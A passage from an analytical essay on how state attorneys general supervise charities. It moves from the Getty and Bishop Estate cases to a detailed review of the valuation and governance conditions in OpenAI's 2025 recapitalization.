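This outcome was sensible if the losses were as small as the office said, but outsiders could not check. *The Getty Report*, a blog post by an arts journalist (CultureGrrl, 2006), pointed out that the office's 12-page public report gave no total for Munitz's improper expenses and no figures for comparable executives' pay. The office called its evidence exempt from disclosure, and the Getty refused to release its own. The journalist's doubt about the land sale seems misplaced, since Broad paid $2 million for land that an independent expert had valued at $1.8 million. But her general complaint is fair, because an office that tells the public a charity has recovered its losses ought to say what they were.

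The secrecy mattered more because Lockyer and Munitz were friends. The Los Angeles Times' *Lockyer Admits to Lunch With Getty's Ex-Chief* reported that they had met alone at a pizza restaurant in January 2006, during the investigation, and that Munitz told Lockyer he planned to resign. Lockyer said they had not discussed the case and that he saw no reason to withdraw from it, though he had more than once asked his staff to hurry. Belinda Johns, who ran the charitable trusts division, said he had never interfered in an investigation. Nothing suggests she was wrong, but Lockyer should have handed the case to someone else.

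The law may explain part of the leniency. In the Los Angeles Times' *State Ends Inquiry, Names Monitor for Getty Trust*, Senator Charles Grassley, then chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, said the attorney general had to "take a pass" on executive pay and business dealings with trustees because the rules were limited or unclear.

### Why enforcement may be weak

Small staffs are the simplest explanation for limited enforcement. An office with the equivalent of half a full-time lawyer cannot spend two years on one foundation, and the foundation's lawyers know it. Lott and colleagues found that large and small offices were about equally likely to make some use of most enforcement tools, but larger ones were more likely to pursue criminal remedies and seek repayment to the charity. A follow-up brief from the Urban Institute linked staffing to the scope of enforcement and outreach. Staffing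 does not explain everything, however, since California's experienced division learned of the Getty's problems from a newspaper.

Most states elect their attorneys general, and supervising foundations wins few votes. People who lose money to a fake charity complain and can vote, while the beneficiaries of a large foundation seldom know when a trustee has cheated them. The survey is consistent with this. When the researchers asked officials at 39 offices about their most common areas of enforcement, 62% named fundraising abuses and only 36% named charity governance. But fundraising fraud may simply be more common or easier to prove.

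Elections can also lead an attorney general to act, though not always for the charity's benefit. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the charitable trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company from selling it.

A large foundation also builds local ties by employing people, making grants and hiring the best local lawyers, and its trustees tend to know the officials who supervise them. In Hawaii, the justices who chose the Bishop Estate's trustees also heard the estate's cases. The Getty inquiry shows that friendship can damage confidence in an inquiry's outcome even if it doesn't affect the outcome. The IRS was better placed to act in Hawaii partly because its officials' careers did not depend on anyone there.

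Both investigations began with newspapers, as did Delaware's review of OpenAI, partly because regulators and journalists often read the same documents. In the survey, 88% of offices said they used GuideStar, a public database of charities' tax returns. Newspapers are good at exposing spending that outrages ordinary readers, such as first-class flights and million-dollar fees. They are less likely to notice that a foundation with a controlling stake in a company has stopped using its votes for its mission, because that produces no expense claims.

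The filings often reveal little. Three-fifths of the jurisdictions in the survey required charities to register, and fewer than half of the states required independently audited accounts. A hurried reader can miss a problem even in detailed accounts. King and colleagues found a $34 million loss at Bishop Estate in a footnote. The results of investigations are often confidential too, so donors and other regulators may have no way to learn from the problems an office finds.

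### Quiet settlements and deterrence

The number of lawsuits may understate enforcement. In the survey, 98% of offices said they wrote to charities about violations, 88% obtained settlement agreements and 85% resolved matters informally. Informal resolutions rarely produce a press release, partly because an attorney general has to protect charities as well as police them, and bad publicity can reduce donations to an honest charity. A letter that persuades a board to repay money may serve the public better than a lawsuit paid for partly with the charity's own funds.

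Deterrence is even harder to see, because directors who drop a conflicted deal when their lawyer mentions the attorney general leave no case to count. Lott and colleagues concluded that the states do more than people in the charitable sector assume. Of the six authors, one worked for New York's attorney general and another, Belinda Johns, had retired from California's office. Their experience makes these two well informed, but also more likely than most to think well of such offices.

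The survey data cannot show whether enforcement out of public view succeeds. The survey covered which tools the offices used but not how often they used them. Only about half of the offices that answered said they tracked enforcement actions in their own state, so many of them could not have given a reliable count.

Attorney general offices could provide better evidence by publishing an anonymized list of closed matters, showing how each began, how serious it was and what the charity recovered. If quiet enforcement works, the list should include large foundations whose problems the office found on its own and fixed before any journalist noticed. A list made up mainly of late filings and small fundraisers would support the critics.

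Random audits would test deterrence more directly. Auditors could examine 200 foundations of similar size, half in states with large charity offices and half in states with almost no charity staff. If the threat of enforcement deters misconduct, insider deals and excessive pay should be rarer in the first group. Auditors could also compare charities in a single state before and after it doubled or halved its charity staff for budget reasons. Hawaii after 1997 would be less useful, because the scandal may have frightened trustees as much as the new charity unit did.

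Until someone collects such evidence, the Bishop and Getty cases favour the critics, though only moderately. The deputy attorney general's 1990 letter was the kind of quiet warning that is supposed to work, but Bishop Estate went on to spend millions on lobbying. The Getty trustees approved Munitz's expenses without reviewing them, so fear of the attorney general evidently did not make them careful. However, both cases are well known because oversight failed. A foundation that changed course after a private letter would not have caused a scandal, and nobody knows how many foundations have changed course this way.

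## OpenAI's recapitalization: the review and the price of the nonprofit's claim

OpenAI's nonprofit is a large charity that changed course under pressure from two attorneys general, neither of whom had to sue. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. By October 2025, the nonprofit had agreed to keep control and had exchanged its old financial claim on the business for about 26% of the shares in OpenAI Group. Public documents explain fairly well how the plan for control changed, but they contain much less information about whether 26% was a fair price for that claim.

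### The charity and its capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. A coalition of nonprofits quoted the certificate's terms in a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) to California's attorney general. The corporation was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public, and to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The certificate irrevocably dedicated the corporation's property to these purposes and barred private persons from profiting from it.

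Backers promised $1 billion when OpenAI launched. The nonprofit raised $130.5 million in donations, according to *An Open Letter* (2025) by Not for Private Gain, a group of legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees. The donations were far too small to pay for the computing power needed for the most advanced AI models.

In 2019 the board therefore created a for-profit subsidiary whose investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, which gave up this residual claim in 2025. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors signed agreements that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their returns. The nonprofit transferred substantially all of its intellectual property to the subsidiary, and its staff and computing resources moved there too.

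In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI treated the nonprofit's residual claim as substantial, predicting that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees.

### The two reviews and the reversal

In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to move control of its core business to a public benefit corporation. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October. On 6 December a California deputy attorney general wrote to ask how OpenAI would transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what the assets were worth, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*.

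California may have started investigating first. In a statement that TipRanks reprinted in October 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had investigated for "the last year and a half", which would put the start in spring 2024, before the plan was public. The consumer group Public Citizen had been urging the states to act since the nonprofit's board tried and failed to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

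OpenAI published its plan on 27 December 2024. The new company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own shares in it and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the provision giving the company control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI also cited its talks with the two offices and advice from civic leaders. Public campaigns and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early donor, added to the pressure, so the change cannot be credited to the attorneys general alone. But they were the only outsiders with undisputed standing to enforce the nonprofit's purpose, and OpenAI needed them not to object.

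In *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, OpenAI's board chairman, Bret Taylor, later put the nonprofit's planned stake at more than $100 billion. OpenAI gave California notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October 2025. Bonta's office signed its agreement on 27 October. Jennings announced the next day that she would not object, and OpenAI completed the deal immediately.

### What the critics argued and how OpenAI replied

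More than 50 organisations signed the petition of 9 April 2025, including the San Francisco Foundation, which had lost the Buck case, and the California Wellness Foundation and the California Endowment, which the Health Net and Blue Cross conversions had created. The signatories asked Bonta to halt the restructuring, calculate the full value of the nonprofit's assets and have OpenAI transfer that value to independent charities. The coalition's press release, San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, put the sum at up to $300 billion.

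Not for Private Gain, a letter sent to both attorneys general on 17 April, argued that the nonprofit should stay in control because no amount of money would do more for its charitable purpose than control of a leading AI company. The petitioners were more willing to let OpenAI leave the nonprofit's control if it paid in full. Not for Private Gain interpreted the purpose better, because a charity that exists to make AGI go well cannot easily buy that result with grants.

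OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition on 15 May, ten days after the reversal, in a 13-page letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

The petitioners had written that OpenAI proposed to end all of the nonprofit's control over its core work. The lawyers replied that this was "just not true", because the nonprofit would appoint the new company's directors and could remove them at any time. The reply was accurate in May, but the petitioners had described the plan as it stood in April. Obsolete, the newsletter that first published the letter, made this point in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

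Not for Private Gain made a better argument, which still applied after the reversal. The old subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission above any obligation to make a profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance the stated benefit against the interests of shareholders and others the company affects, as OpenAI acknowledged in its letter. The finance chief of SoftBank, the Japanese investor that had put $30 billion into OpenAI, said of the new plan that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed". The attorneys general later obtained conditions that partly answer the objection, chiefly for decisions about safety.

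The petitioners also accused the nonprofit of letting private interests take its charitable assets, beginning with the 2019 transfer. They weakened their case by conceding that the transfer was "technically acceptable", since the nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary. They objected that this control failed when the board tried to use it against Altman. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the nonprofit had received fair value in 2019. In exchange for its assets, it got a capped stake of its own, at a price based on an independent valuation, in addition to the residual claim. The lawyers said the nonprofit's charitable assets now consisted mainly of those two interests, and that nobody had diverted them.

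This is a good answer about 2019, provided the valuation was sound. But it made the 2025 recapitalization more consequential, because if the two interests were the charity's main assets, the recapitalization would exchange nearly everything it owned.

The petitioners attributed employees' support for Altman's return to the employees' financial stakes, and OpenAI said there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". A former employee who had signed the staff letter backing Altman told Obsolete that a sale of employees' shares was under way at the time and that people had millions of dollars at stake. One anonymous account cannot establish why hundreds of people supported him. The legal point does not depend on their motives, because a board that cannot dismiss its chief executive has less control than its documents suggest.

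OpenAI had at some point removed the open-source commitment from its certificate. The petitioners called this an unlawful change of purpose for assets that donors had already given, relying on the principle that kept the Queen of Angels assets tied to a hospital. OpenAI's reply did not address this argument. The principle is sound but harder to apply here, because the commitment's wording, "seek to" and "when applicable", left the board wide discretion. The petitioners also accepted that there are reasons for concern about open-source AI.

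They also argued that OpenAI's business served private investors so heavily that the nonprofit no longer deserved its tax exemption. By their account, Microsoft had invested $10 billion in return for a 49% stake and up to 75% of profits until it recovered its money. The nonprofit would get nothing for years and then no more than 2% of profits for the foreseeable future. OpenAI replied that charities may work through businesses that also benefit private parties, and cited the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser. The comparison is weak because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its subsidiary and shares none of the profits with outside investors. In any case, the IRS decides whether the nonprofit keeps its tax exemption.

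The last major disagreement was about precedent. The petitioners wanted Bonta to apply the full-value rule from the health insurance conversions of the 1990s. OpenAI said that nothing was being converted and that the statutes in those cases covered only health facilities. OpenAI was right about the statutes, but the rule follows from general charity law, and Blue Cross had eventually failed with a similar argument about its "restructuring". A stronger distinction is that OpenAI's nonprofit would keep the power to choose the company's directors, a power the charity in the Health Net case never had.

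OpenAI claimed that it needed to restructure to survive. Its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because the company could not offer ordinary shares, and that the money it did raise depended on a restructuring. Obsolete contrasted this with a Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Both could be true, since a round can fill up even if many investors stay away. The restructuring condition is more important because it affects what the nonprofit could have had if it had refused the deal.

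### What the nonprofit exchanged

At closing, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives these figures, which imply a value of $500 billion for the whole company. All shares gain equally from any rise in value, so returns are no longer capped.

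The foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to acquire more shares. If OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the foundation gets additional shares, and the number grows the further the price is above that level. OpenAI describes the additional equity as "significant" but does not give the exact trigger price or the number of shares.

A tenfold rise in the share price over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. If the number of shares stayed the same, that would take the company's value from $500 billion to $5 trillion. But OpenAI is likely to issue many new shares, which would raise its total value without necessarily raising the share price. With 20% more shares, the company would have to reach $6 trillion before the warrant paid anything.

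The nonprofit also gave up its exclusive claim to AGI technologies, which is hard to price. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that these technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's contract gave the company no rights to them. Under the new terms, Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including AGI models that an independent panel has verified, according to Fortune (2025).

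### When the old claim was worth more

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and received much less in return. Whether he is right depends mostly on the size of the profit caps, which OpenAI did not give in its account of the deal.

Suppose, for illustration, that the caps on everyone else's returns totalled $250 billion, and ignore the warrant. Let T be the total, in billions of dollars, that the company ever pays out to its owners. Under the old structure the nonprofit would get whatever was left after the first 250, or T − 250. Under the new one it gets 0.26T. These are equal when T = 250 ÷ 0.74, or about $338 billion. The nonprofit would get more under the old structure only if the company paid out more than that.

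| Total paid out | Old claim | Old claim as share of total | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | nothing | 0% | $26 billion |
| $250 billion | nothing | 0% | $65 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | 26% | $88 billion |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | 50% | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | 75% | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | 95% | $1.3 trillion |

The exchange protected the nonprofit if OpenAI did moderately well or badly, but cost it a great deal if OpenAI did extremely well. Because the foundation took shares, it had less to fear from a low estimate of the company's total value than the charity did in Health Net's first plan. Its risk was that the negotiators would settle on too small a percentage of the company. The old claim would be worth a larger share of the company the more OpenAI succeeded, so a cautious forecast would have favoured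 the investors.

The $500 billion valuation allows a rough check of whether the foundation's 26% was fair. If its fair share was $130 billion, the capped interests must have been worth the other $370 billion. Since a capped interest cannot be worth more than its cap, on these figures 26% was fair only if the caps totalled at least $370 billion, or if something else made the old claim less valuable than the example assumes. If the caps had totalled $250 billion, the nonprofit's part would have been worth at least $250 billion, nearly twice the $130 billion it received.

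The old claim could be less valuable for several reasons, the most important being that the caps might not have been fixed. If they had started at $250 billion and grown by 20% a year for 15 years, with no payments during that time, they would have reached about $3.9 trillion. The old claim would then have been worth more than a 26% stake only if the company paid out more than $5.2 trillion. New investors would also have added new caps or refused to accept any. According to Not for Private Gain, credible reports said that recent investments already depended on removing the cap.

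The company might also have been worth less under its old structure. If investors had stayed away and its value had been only $350 billion, caps of $250 billion would have guaranteed the nonprofit an interest worth $100 billion, which is less than it received. This is the best argument for the deal, but it is somewhat circular, because part of the risk of losing investors came from funding terms that OpenAI had itself accepted. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to complete the restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure the full $40 billion of a funding round led by SoftBank.

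Timing also favoured the new shares. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have been paid last and might have waited decades, but it can sell the new shares or borrow against them much sooner. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar received in 20 years is worth about 15 cents today. Taylor (2025) stressed in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". A charity that wants to reduce the dangers of AGI has good reason to prefer getting money early.

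Uncertainty about the company's payout raised the average value of the nonprofit's old claim, but it also created a risk that the charity would receive nothing. Suppose the company has an even chance of paying out $1 trillion or nothing, for an average of $500 billion. A 26% stake is then worth $130 billion on average, and the old claim is worth $375 billion. If a payout of $500 billion were certain, the old claim would be worth $250 billion. But under the uncertain payout, the old claim would leave the charity with nothing half the time, and directors could prudently accept a lower average in return for more safety.

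When OpenAI Group issues shares to new investors, it dilutes the foundation's new stake. If the number of shares rose by 20%, for example, the foundation's 26% would fall to 21.7%. The foundation loses no value if the new investors pay a fair price, because it then owns a smaller part of a more valuable company.

The example also leaves out the nonprofit's own capped stake from 2019. If $5 billion of the $250 billion in caps belonged to the nonprofit, the break-even point would fall to about $331 billion.

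Finally, the example leaves out the value of control. The foundation kept its Class N shares, so on OpenAI's account it sold no control and nobody owed it a premium. But if the new structure weakened its control, the foundation should have been paid for the loss. Outside estimates do not settle the amount. A day before OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, Public Citizen's co-president estimated the premium for control at $30 billion or more. In February 2025 Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. That is less than $130 billion, but it was 62% of the $157 billion at which investors had last valued the company. OpenAI dismissed the bid as a ploy by a competitor. Because the bid was also for control, it is a poor guide to the value of a 26% stake without control. The coalition's figure of up to $300 billion is too high for the nonprofit's claim, because it matched investors' valuation of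 the entire company that spring.

### What the attorneys general disclosed about the price

Jennings hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction. The Delaware Department of Justice said that one of her three aims was fair treatment of the nonprofit, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. Her announcement does not give a valuation of the nonprofit's old claim, a range of fair percentages or Moelis's conclusion. Moelis presumably did not find the terms plainly unfair, since Jennings let the deal proceed, but the announcement does not show how close the question was.

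California was more guarded about price. In its agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General relied on several representations in promising not to object, including one that the recapitalization was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Investment banks usually write only "fair" in their opinions. The "or" may be loose drafting, but it lets OpenAI satisfy the clause by showing only that the terms were reasonable.

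In the agreement, the California attorney general's office stated that it was "expressly and solely relying" on information and representations that OpenAI had asserted to be true. The office did not itself certify the price. Its promise not to object depended on OpenAI having omitted no material facts, and it reserved all its rights. If OpenAI had withheld an important valuation, California would therefore have a good argument for reopening the matter.

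The OpenAI foundation's board consulted independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. OpenAI does not name the advisers or summarise their advice. None of the three main public accounts of the deal, by OpenAI and the two states, includes a fairness analysis.

Publishing a detailed valuation would have exposed OpenAI's forecasts to its competitors, and Jennings could hardly have negotiated well after disclosing the lowest percentage she would accept. These reasons for confidentiality weaken once a deal has closed, so the attorneys general could at least have published the total of the caps, the method their advisers used and the range of results. As with the Getty inquiry, the public has to trust that officials checked numbers it cannot see.

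A court might not have demanded much more. Under the Kirby test, OpenAI could have argued that the charity's next best alternative was a stake in a company short of money. A judge might still have required the foundation's directors to prove that the exchange was fair, because nearly all of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Delaware's choice not to object has probably made the price harder to challenge later, unless new facts come out, because the Kirby court treated an attorney general's failure to challenge a deal as ratifying it.

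### The year-end figures

The nonprofit's tax filing for 2025 gave the first official values of its stake after the deal. The New York Times obtained the filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report. On 31 December 2025, the foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI Group equity and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

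The nonprofit already owned a very valuable residual claim, and the recapitalization turned it into shares that are much easier to value. The foundation had begun the year with about $14 million on hand, but that figure evidently did not include a market value for the claim, so it would be wrong to conclude that the deal made the foundation $167 billion richer.

The $26.8 billion presumably represents the warrant. If so, it is surprisingly high, at about 19% of the value of the shares. A right that pays only after a more than tenfold rise could be worth that much if it covers a very large number of shares, or if the people who valued it gave substantial weight to the possibility of enormous gains. The second explanation would help the critics, because the old claim, with fixed caps, would have beaten a 26% stake by the widest margin if gains were enormous. OpenAI's leaked accounts do not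 resolve this. Quartz (2026) reported a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants, but did not say whether that included the foundation's warrant.

The stake has almost certainly gained value since then. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in June 2026, when the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing. A public prospectus would normally disclose the trigger price of a warrant this size and the number of shares it covers. Outsiders could then estimate what the foundation received, but to judge the exchange they would also need to know the caps that the exchange replaced.

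## The Delaware and California conditions on OpenAI

California published its attorney general's whole agreement with OpenAI, so outsiders can examine the terms on control more closely than the price. The agreement has 28 numbered paragraphs. Most of the first 21 are commitments about how the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group will operate. The rest cover the attorney general's promise not to object and the agreement's legal effect.

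A spokesman for Jennings said that Delaware does not often intervene at the level of a corporation's charter, and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Owen Lefkon, her director of fraud and consumer protection, took part in the OpenAI talks with support from Moelis and the New York law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman.

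Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the California and Delaware documents paragraph by paragraph and found that nearly every California commitment has a Delaware counterpart. Delaware can seem to have obtained much less because its Department of Justice listed only eight commitments in its announcement.

| Commitment | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | 2 | 1 |
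| Foundation and company have the same mission | 3 | 2 |
| Foundation must approve six kinds of action | 7 | 5 |
| Only the mission counts on safety and security | 8 | 6 |
| Safety and Security Committee | 9–11 | 7–9 |
| Free services for the foundation | 13 | 11 |
| Second director outside the company's board | 14 | 12 |
| Public reports and regular meetings | 17, 18 | 15, 16 |
| 21 days' notice of certain changes | 19 | 17 |
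| Experts at the foundation's expense | 20 | 18 |
| Headquarters in California, and notice of a move | 1, 19(d) | none |
| Charitable assets in California | 6 | none |

The commitments that only California obtained concern OpenAI's presence in the state. Paragraph 1 keeps both headquarters there, subject to both boards' fiduciary duties, so the directors could still move them if they thought the mission required it. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general mentioned this concession alongside safety and the proper use of charitable assets. The concession is partly ordinary local politics, but it also keeps the foundation within reach of California's charity law.

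### Control through the Class N shares

Under paragraph 2, the foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and can also remove them, as long as the foundation holds the Class N shares. The California HealthCare Foundation was in a much weaker position. It owned 80% of WellPoint but had to vote for the WellPoint board's nominees.

Paragraph 7 protects the shares by requiring the foundation's written approval before the company can:

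- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the part of its charter that states its mission;
- sell material assets or agree to a "deemed liquidation event", a term from venture finance that usually covers mergers and sales of the company;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create or issue other shares that vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for a class called Class B, such as when the company issues it in an acquisition;
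- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N shares.

These rights prevent the company from taking away the foundation's power without its consent, but they do not let the foundation run the company the way the nonprofit's board could under the 2019 structure. They do not cover budgets, ordinary fundraising or the choice of chief executive.

The chief executive's position has become more secure. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* reported testimony by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. A majority of the foundation's directors could still get around the rule by first removing the chief executive's supporters from the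 company's board, but that would be a more open fight than the one the nonprofit lost in 2023.

The foundation also shares its power to remove directors with other shareholders. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the company's charter lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The group worried that investors could use this vote to remove directors they thought took the mission too seriously.

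The risk is small for now. Assuming one vote per ordinary share, the foundation held 26% of the votes at closing, so a removal it opposed would have needed about 90% of the other shareholders' votes. Microsoft, with 27%, could have blocked the removal by siding with the foundation. The foundation would also choose the replacement. But the risk grows as the foundation's ordinary stake shrinks, and if it sold all of its ordinary shares, two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes would be enough.

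### Mission and money in safety decisions

Paragraph 3 gives the company the same mission as the foundation, but for most decisions the company's directors must still balance that mission against shareholders' interests. Paragraph 8 requires them to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". The company's charter contains this rule, so it binds the directors even without attorney general oversight.

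Suppose the company could earn $2 billion by releasing a model two months early, before the model's safety tests are complete. The directors may consider how the model would benefit users and what harm it might cause, but they cannot count the $2 billion as a benefit to shareholders. They could still argue that the revenue serves the mission because the company needs it to build safe AGI before a less careful rival does. Taylor made a similar connection when he wrote that the foundation's stake, which pays for its charitable work, will gain value as the company succeeds. A court would have difficulty determining the directors' real motive, so the rule will probably work best against directors who leave a record of putting profit first.

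The scope of the rule is also uncertain. Paragraph 8 extends it to everything the Safety and Security Committee does, but the agreement does not otherwise define safety and security. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the rule does not clearly cover other decisions where commercial interests may conflict with the mission, such as lobbying. If OpenAI Group opposed a safety law because compliance would be expensive, its directors could argue that the usual balancing applied.

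Both states also required the company to adopt the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles, as its guide to carrying out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". The Charter may be difficult to enforce. Paragraph 4 of the California agreement requires the company to publish it and describes its principles as the ones the company will use. But Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI would have to put the promise in the company's certificate of incorporation for it to legally bind the company.

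### The Safety and Security Committee

The foundation's most direct power over the company's products is through its Safety and Security Committee. Paragraph 9 keeps the committee within the foundation and requires a contract giving it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the committee can order safety measures and halt a model's release even when the applicable risk thresholds would allow the release. Without that provision, the company could have argued that it was free to release any model that passed its own tests.

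The agreement is less clear about models the company is still training or using internally. The committee oversees both development and deployment, but paragraph 11 describes its powers as going "up to and including" a halt to a release. OpenAI could read this to mean that halting a release is the committee's strongest power. The attorney general could reply that a committee with oversight of development must be able to halt development when that is the only way to make it safe.

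The details may be in a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. Paragraph 9 gives the committee the powers in that resolution and requires the committee's approval right to match OpenAI's pre-recapitalization practice. The resolution was not public when OpenAI signed, and outsiders could not observe the practice. However, the attorney general does receive a copy of the contract.

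Paragraph 10 requires the committee's chair to sit on the foundation's board but not the company's. The chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives all the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety.

But the power to halt a release belongs to the committee, not to Kolter alone, and no term keeps its other members off the company's board. OpenAI had named four members before the recapitalization. Since every foundation director except Kolter also joined the company's board, he would have needed the votes of company directors to halt a release. Paragraph 8 requires those directors to consider only the mission when they sit on the committee, but they would still know what they had heard about revenue at the company's board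 meetings.

### Directors and support for the foundation

Paragraph 14 requires a second foundation director to be off the company's board within one year of the recapitalization. The California wording refers to "at least one current NFP director", while Delaware's announcement refers to two directors who will not serve on the company's board. If "current" means a director who was already in office when the parties signed, OpenAI could not meet California's condition by recruiting an outsider. Not For Private Gain called for a newcomer with expertise in safety, who would arguably be more useful to the foundation than an existing director who had left the company's board.

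Paragraph 15 requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Employees and managers don't qualify, nor does anyone with a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, but the company's board decides whether a director has such a conflict. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI already considered some directors independent although they had dealings with it through other organisations. The attorney general could challenge a determination made in bad faith, but would have trouble overturning a lenient one made in good faith.

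Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each. Under paragraph 21, the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. Lawyers chosen by the foundation would have been better, since the training is meant to keep directors from putting the company's interests ahead of the mission.

The foundation can use the company's staff, research, AI models and technical support for free. If the two disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs, paragraph 13 lets the foundation's board decide, and the company cannot end the arrangement without the foundation's consent. This is one of the strongest terms in the agreement, because a safety committee without its own engineers depends on the company for nearly everything it knows. But the foundation has to ask for the help, and the company has not broken its promise if the foundation's directors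 never do.

### Reports, meetings and notice

Paragraph 17 requires the company to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Delaware law does not normally require a public benefit corporation to report to the public. Paragraph 17 does not specify what the report must contain, so a report could describe the company's achievements at length and omit the committee's decisions.

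Members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior staff of the company must be available four times a year, or more if necessary. Not For Private Gain suggested that this might lead to more oversight in practice than under the old structure, even though the foundation now controls less of the business. An attorney general always had the power to ask questions, but regular meetings mean the office need not wait for a newspaper story, as it did with the Getty Trust.

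Under paragraph 19, the foundation must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, or a charter amendment that takes away its sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces the rights of the Class N shares. California also gets notice before either headquarters leaves the state. The notice must include all material facts, or the 21 days do not begin.

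Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general hire experts to review these transactions and charge the foundation for the reasonable cost. This removes one of the main obstacles for small charity offices, but the foundation pays, rather than the company whose investors may benefit.

### How California could enforce the agreement

Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, whose authority both sides accept. This makes simple terms much easier for the attorney general to enforce. If the company published no report for a year, the office could ask the court to order one without proving that any director was disloyal or careless. The agreement offers little advantage over an ordinary lawsuit for vaguer terms, such as the promise in paragraph 12 to continue measures that reduce risks to teenagers, because the parties would first argue about what OpenAI had promised.

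The agreement sets no fines or other penalties. The attorney general would have to persuade a judge to order OpenAI to comply or to grant some other remedy.

Another weakness is that the foundation is the only OpenAI entity named as a party to the agreement. A lawyer for one of its subsidiaries signed on its behalf on 27 October 2025, and OpenAI Group's charter was filed with Delaware the next day. The foundation therefore promised that a company it controls would publish reports and appoint independent directors. This works well while the foundation has control. If it gave up control, it might be unable to make the company keep those promises, and the company could argue that it never made them.

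California's attorney general kept considerable freedom to act outside the agreement. Paragraph 22 makes the promise not to object conditional on the accuracy of OpenAI's information, paragraph 23 preserves both sides' rights in other transactions and lawsuits, and paragraph 28 reserves all the attorney general's rights. OpenAI could not defend a future breach of trust by citing California's approval of its structure.

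The agreement has no expiry date, and paragraph 27 allows termination only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot end it alone. But a later attorney general sympathetic to the company could release OpenAI with a signed letter, and the agreement does not require a judge's approval or a public hearing first. Even then, the foundation's ordinary duties under charity law would continue.

### What Delaware could enforce

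OpenAI might argue that the Delaware statement is not a contract, because it sets out the attorney general's position and the commitments she based it on. Jennings could answer that OpenAI made those commitments to get her non-objection, and that she gave it in return. She could also argue that the non-objection lapses if OpenAI breaks the conditions, which would let her challenge the recapitalization itself. That threat weakens as investors and employees come to rely on the new shares.

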